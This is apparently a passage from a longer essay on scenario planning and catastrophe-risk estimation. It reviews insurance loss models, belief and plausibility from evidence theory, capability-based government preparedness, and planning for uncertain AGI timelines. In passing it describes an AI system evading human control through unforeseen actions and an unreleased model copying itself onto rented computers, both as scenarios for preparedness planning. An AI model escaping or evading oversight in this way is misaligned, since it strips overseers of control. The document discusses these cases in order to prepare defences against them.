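The sociologist Lee Clarke argues for "possibilistic thinking", which concentrates on how bad an event would be. In *An Interview with Lee Clarke*, he says airline passengers know that a crash is very unlikely, but also know what happens if a plane gets into serious trouble at 30,000 feet. He thinks it is reasonable to worry about both. He wants possibilities to balance probabilities, not replace them, and takes the same position in the abstract of his paper *Possibilistic thinking*.

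Clarke's example of life insurance shows why we need to consider both how bad an outcome would be and how likely it is. People buy life insurance even though they will probably not die soon, because their families would suffer badly if they did. But there is a limit to what they would pay, and the insurer sets the price by estimating how likely they are to die.

*The Rise of the Futurists* (Montgomery and Nelson, 2020) argues that planners who rely on probabilities tend to round small ones down to zero. Planners who think only about possibilities can make the opposite mistake. Under the "one percent doctrine", which the paper connects with American fears about Iraqi weapons, a threat with a 1% chance of being real counts as a certainty. A government that applied this rule to 100 such threats would prepare for all of them, though it should expect only about one to be real.

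Preparing for one disaster can also make another more likely. In 1960, 90% of the nuclear war scenarios at the research organisation RAND assumed a surprise attack on the United States. Montgomery and Nelson argue that such scenarios encouraged the government to keep weapons ready for immediate launch, which increased the risk of an accidental or malicious launch.

### Separating the writers from the underwriters

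*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes that some people write the scenarios and others estimate their probabilities. It divides catastrophes into those that have happened, those that have been imagined but have not happened, and those that nobody has imagined. Event B is in the second class. Each new scenario moves an event from the third class to the second, where people can try to estimate its cost and frequency.

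One method uses two teams. The first writes a detailed scenario. The second, made up of underwriters who price risks for insurance companies, estimates how often such an event would happen and how much it would cost. The organisers add the result to a running total, publish it with the scenario, and begin again.

The total rests on a standard insurance model:

X(t) = ΣZᵢ

Here X(t) is the total loss up to time t, and Zᵢ is the loss from the i-th catastrophe. The sum runs over all the catastrophes that have happened by then, and their number is random. If they happen λ times a year on average and each costs ξ on average, the expected loss is λξ a year. A $50 billion disaster that happens once in 100 years on average adds $500 million a year to the expected loss.

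Carpenter and colleagues separate the teams so that underwriters can read a terrifying story and still decide that it would almost never happen. This should reduce the distortion from vivid stories, but underwriters can be frightened too. Carpenter and colleagues find that frightened underwriters are most likely to cause a false alarm early on, when the total depends on only a few scenarios.

They also want scenarios to include at least one point where a different action would have prevented the disaster. In a story about event B, this might be when staff try to stop the fleet and find the phone networks down. The company could then install a backup, even if the underwriters' numbers were wrong.

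#### The terrorism insurance exercise

The US Treasury already runs something similar. Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, insurers must estimate what they would lose in imaginary attacks. Carpenter and colleagues quote a 2024 request that described a radioactive bomb in Atlanta, including the street corner, date, time and affected neighbourhoods. Insurers had to estimate their losses from property damage, interrupted business and workers' injury claims.

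The extra details make the attack less likely, but they help each insurer calculate its losses by looking up its customers in those neighbourhoods.

The exercise is only a partial precedent for *Dark Speculation*, because it mainly involves estimating losses, not frequencies. Frequencies are harder to estimate. The chance of an attack on that corner on that morning is practically zero, so an underwriter would have to estimate the chance of a broader class of event, such as any radioactive bomb in a large American city, and would then face the reference class problem.

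#### Is it better than using history alone?

Carpenter and colleagues compare their method with an analyst who relies on past events and has only a probability π of noticing an imagined risk. On average, this analyst's estimate is lower than theirs by

(1 − π)λξ

for each imagined risk. Suppose past disasters imply losses of $200 million a year, and the $50 billion disaster adds $500 million. If the analyst has a 20% chance of noticing it, the analyst's average estimate is $300 million, compared with $700 million from the scenario method.

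Carpenter and colleagues call this $400 million gap the analyst's "bias", but they measure it against their own method's estimate and not against the truth. If the underwriters made the disaster seem ten times too frequent, the analyst would be closer:

| Expected yearly loss | Underwriters are right | Disaster is ten times rarer |
|---|---|---|
| True value | $700 million | $250 million |
| Scenario method | $700 million | $700 million |
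| History alone, on average | $300 million | $300 million |

The comparison therefore depends on the quality of the underwriters' estimates. Carpenter and colleagues assume that errors in the estimated losses average out to zero, and their main result takes the estimated frequencies as given. For disasters that have never happened, we have little reason to expect that the errors will average out or that the frequencies will be reliable. They say that even biased scenario writing is better than none if it produces new scenarios, but this holds only if the underwriters' estimates are accurate enough.

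The model also assumes that one catastrophe does not make another more likely, although Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that attacks may come in a series after someone discovers a new weakness. It treats each round of scenario writing as independent, too. But two scenarios may overlap, such as a power cut that strands taxis and a taxi failure that blocks repair crews, and adding both would count some disasters twice.

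The argument about the spread of losses is more convincing. In 99 years out of 100, the $50 billion disaster costs nothing, so its yearly losses average $500 million but have a standard deviation of about $5 billion. An insurer that had never considered this disaster would underestimate how bad a single year could be, and might hold too little money to pay the claims.

However many scenarios analysts write, they cannot estimate the risk from failures nobody has imagined. Carpenter and colleagues warn that writing many scenarios may make analysts overconfident about what is left. They also raise a problem peculiar to AI: a system trying to evade human control might choose actions that people had not thought of. They suggest keeping some scenarios secret for this reason, but then other planners could not use them.

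### Belief and plausibility

Underwriters in this scheme have to give a single frequency even when they know very little. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) draws on a branch of mathematics called evidence theory and suggests reporting how much they don't know. Lohn works at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

He uses the example of a six-sided die. We have seen three of its sides, one with a star and two blank. The other three are hidden. How likely is a star on the next roll?

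- **Belief** is the strength of the evidence for an outcome. One side in six definitely has a star, so the belief is 1/6.
- **Plausibility** is what remains after removing the evidence against the outcome. Two sides are definitely blank, so the plausibility is 4/6.
- **Probability** is 1/3 if we assume that the hidden sides are like the visible ones.

The 1/3 depends on that assumption. Laplace's rule would give each hidden side a 2/5 chance of having a star, which makes the overall probability about 37%. Belief and plausibility stay the same whatever we assume about the hidden sides, and the gap between them shows how much we don't know.

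For AI risk, Lohn divides an expert's view into evidence for a catastrophe, evidence against it, and ignorance, which must add up to 1. He calculates the probability of a catastrophe by dividing the evidence for it by the total evidence. An expert with 0.25 for, 0.75 against and no ignorance gives a probability of 25%, and so does an expert with 0.001 for, 0.003 against and 0.996 ignorance. But plausibility, which is the evidence for a catastrophe plus ignorance, is 25% for the first expert and 99.7% for the second. A government might reasonably spend more on research after hearing from the second, who has almost no evidence either way.

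Two people can also agree about the evidence for a catastrophe and still give very different probabilities. Lohn shows that a sceptic who gives a probability of 0.1% and a worried expert who gives 25% could both assign the same belief, 0.05%, based on the evidence for a catastrophe. They would disagree only about the evidence against one and how much remains unknown.

Combining experts' estimates is less satisfactory. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If the rest of each estimate represents ignorance, their combined belief is 32%. If the rest represents evidence against a catastrophe, their combined belief is 3% or 4%, depending on the formula. Lohn admits that the formulas can give strange results. He doesn't promise that belief and plausibility will be more accurate than probabilities, and mainly wants people to explain their uncertainty better.

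#### A decision still needs weights

A range of probabilities can settle some decisions but not others. Suppose a $1 ticket pays a prize if a die lands on a star. If the prize is $10, the ticket is worth buying even at the low end of the range, the belief of 1/6, because the average payout is $1.67. If the prize is $1.20, the ticket is not worth buying even at the high end, the plausibility of 4/6, because the average payout is 80 cents.

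With a $4 prize, the average payout is 67 cents at one end of the range and $2.67 at the other. Anyone who cares only about the average payout should buy the ticket if the chance of a star is above 1/4, so they have to judge how likely the hidden sides are to have stars, even if they never write down a number. Tetlock and his co-authors made a similar point about precautionary policies. Lohn partly avoids this objection by recommending that governments keep asking for probabilities and also ask how strong the evidence is on each side.

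### Preparing for many different stories

Some decisions don't require an exact probability because the same preparation helps in many scenarios. At $10 million per death, the value used in one of the Manifold questions, the 50 deaths in event B count as a $500 million loss. A safeguard certain to prevent event B would be worth about $770,000 if the event's probability were 1 in 650, but only $33,000 if it were 1 in 15,000. A $200,000 system for stopping the fleet would be worth buying in the first case but not in the second. If it also helped during cyberattacks and floods, it might be worth buying even at the lower probability.

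In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to governments. They want planners to ask what a government must be able to do across many possible crises instead of ranking the crises by likelihood. For example, influenza topped the UK's list of national risks from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not allow for a disease like Covid-19, which people without symptoms could spread.

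In one scenario, an unreleased AI model copies itself onto rented computers. Planners can ask who would notice, which agency would take charge, and whether that agency would have the legal power to shut the computers down. They can find the answers today without knowing whether a model will ever escape.

Mengesha and colleagues collected scenarios about four risks: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. For each risk they chose three yes-or-no features, such as whether someone intended the harm, and looked for scenarios that covered the eight possible combinations. They then listed 65 things a government might need to do. Raters judge whether each one would help in each scenario, whether the government could do it in time without special preparation, whether anything else could replace it, and what harm it might cause.

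A government can then choose a rule for setting priorities. It might prefer actions that help in the most scenarios without serious side effects, or count only actions that would change the outcome of a crisis. In a pilot covering 13 of the 65 actions, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked at or near the top under almost every rule. The main exception was the rule that counted only actions that would change the outcome. Mobilising institutions met that standard in 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for containing an AI system already in use.

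If a larger study found the same pattern, governments could begin improving coordination before agreeing on which catastrophe was most likely. The pilot is weak evidence for this, because the researchers did the rating themselves and nobody rated any action more than twice. Broad actions such as "mobilising institutions" are also likely to seem helpful in almost any crisis. In the pilot, some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 actions, with no substitutes, so a government that could do only half of them might gain very little.

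This method also needs weights. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that if every scenario counts equally, the choice of scenarios determines the weights. Their example is an American planning list in which 12 of 15 scenarios involved terrorism. On a simple count, an action that helped only in the terrorism scenarios would score 80%, and one that helped only in the other three would score 20%.

#### Plans that depend on the date

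Because it is uncertain when AI will match people at most valuable work, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) recommends using forecasts to choose scenarios to prepare for, instead of planning around one date. Language models drafted most of this RAND report under the direction of human researchers.

Sarma and colleagues separate preparations that are useful on any timeline from those that are useful only on some. A government will need staff who can test AI systems whether powerful AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. Strict near-term safety rules make more sense if it is coming soon, while waiting to see how jobs change makes more sense if it is not. For the second kind of preparation, they suggest deciding in advance what evidence would make the government reconsider, such as AI automating more than half of AI research. They advise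 against making the response automatic, because people often disagree about what a milestone means once it is reached.

They also take seriously the harm that too much preparation can do. Badly designed rules can discourage useful research and favour large companies that can afford to comply. The lost research is hard to see because nobody can count the inventions that people never pursued. Almost any safety spending looks worthwhile if it is compared only with a catastrophe.

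### Do the exercises improve decisions?

The best evidence for using scenarios is that exercises can find gaps in plans. Montgomery and Nelson describe Dark Winter, a 2001 exercise that simulated a smallpox attack on the United States. It showed that hospitals could not handle a sudden rush of patients and that state and federal officials disagreed about what to do. These findings were useful regardless of how likely a smallpox attack was.

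People can find a gap and still not fix it, as the 1998 aircraft exercise showed. Clarke makes a similar point about Hurricane Katrina, which flooded New Orleans in 2005, calling the disaster "predictable and predicted". Engineers had the means to keep the water out. Researchers had already worked out how many residents would not leave and what help they would need, but officials still failed to protect them.

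A story can also prompt people to act even if it is poor evidence that they should. Montgomery and Nelson report that President Bill Clinton increased spending on biological defence after reading *The Cobra Event*, a novel with a biologically implausible plot. The spending may still have been wise.

The newer proposals do not show that their methods help in practice. Carpenter and colleagues present a mathematical argument and suggest trying their method to see whether it is useful. Mengesha and colleagues tested whether people could fill in their ratings, but not whether a government that used them would handle a crisis better. Evidence from forecasting is mixed. Tetlock's scenario exercises did not make experts more accurate, but training in several skills, including scenario building, improved forecasts in a later tournament.

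A fairer test would randomly assign some cities to plan with a varied set of scenarios and others to plan as usual, then give them all a surprise drill based on a scenario none of them had seen. The scenario needs to be new because a city that has rehearsed a power cut should do well in a power-cut drill, whether or not the rehearsal prepared it for other emergencies.
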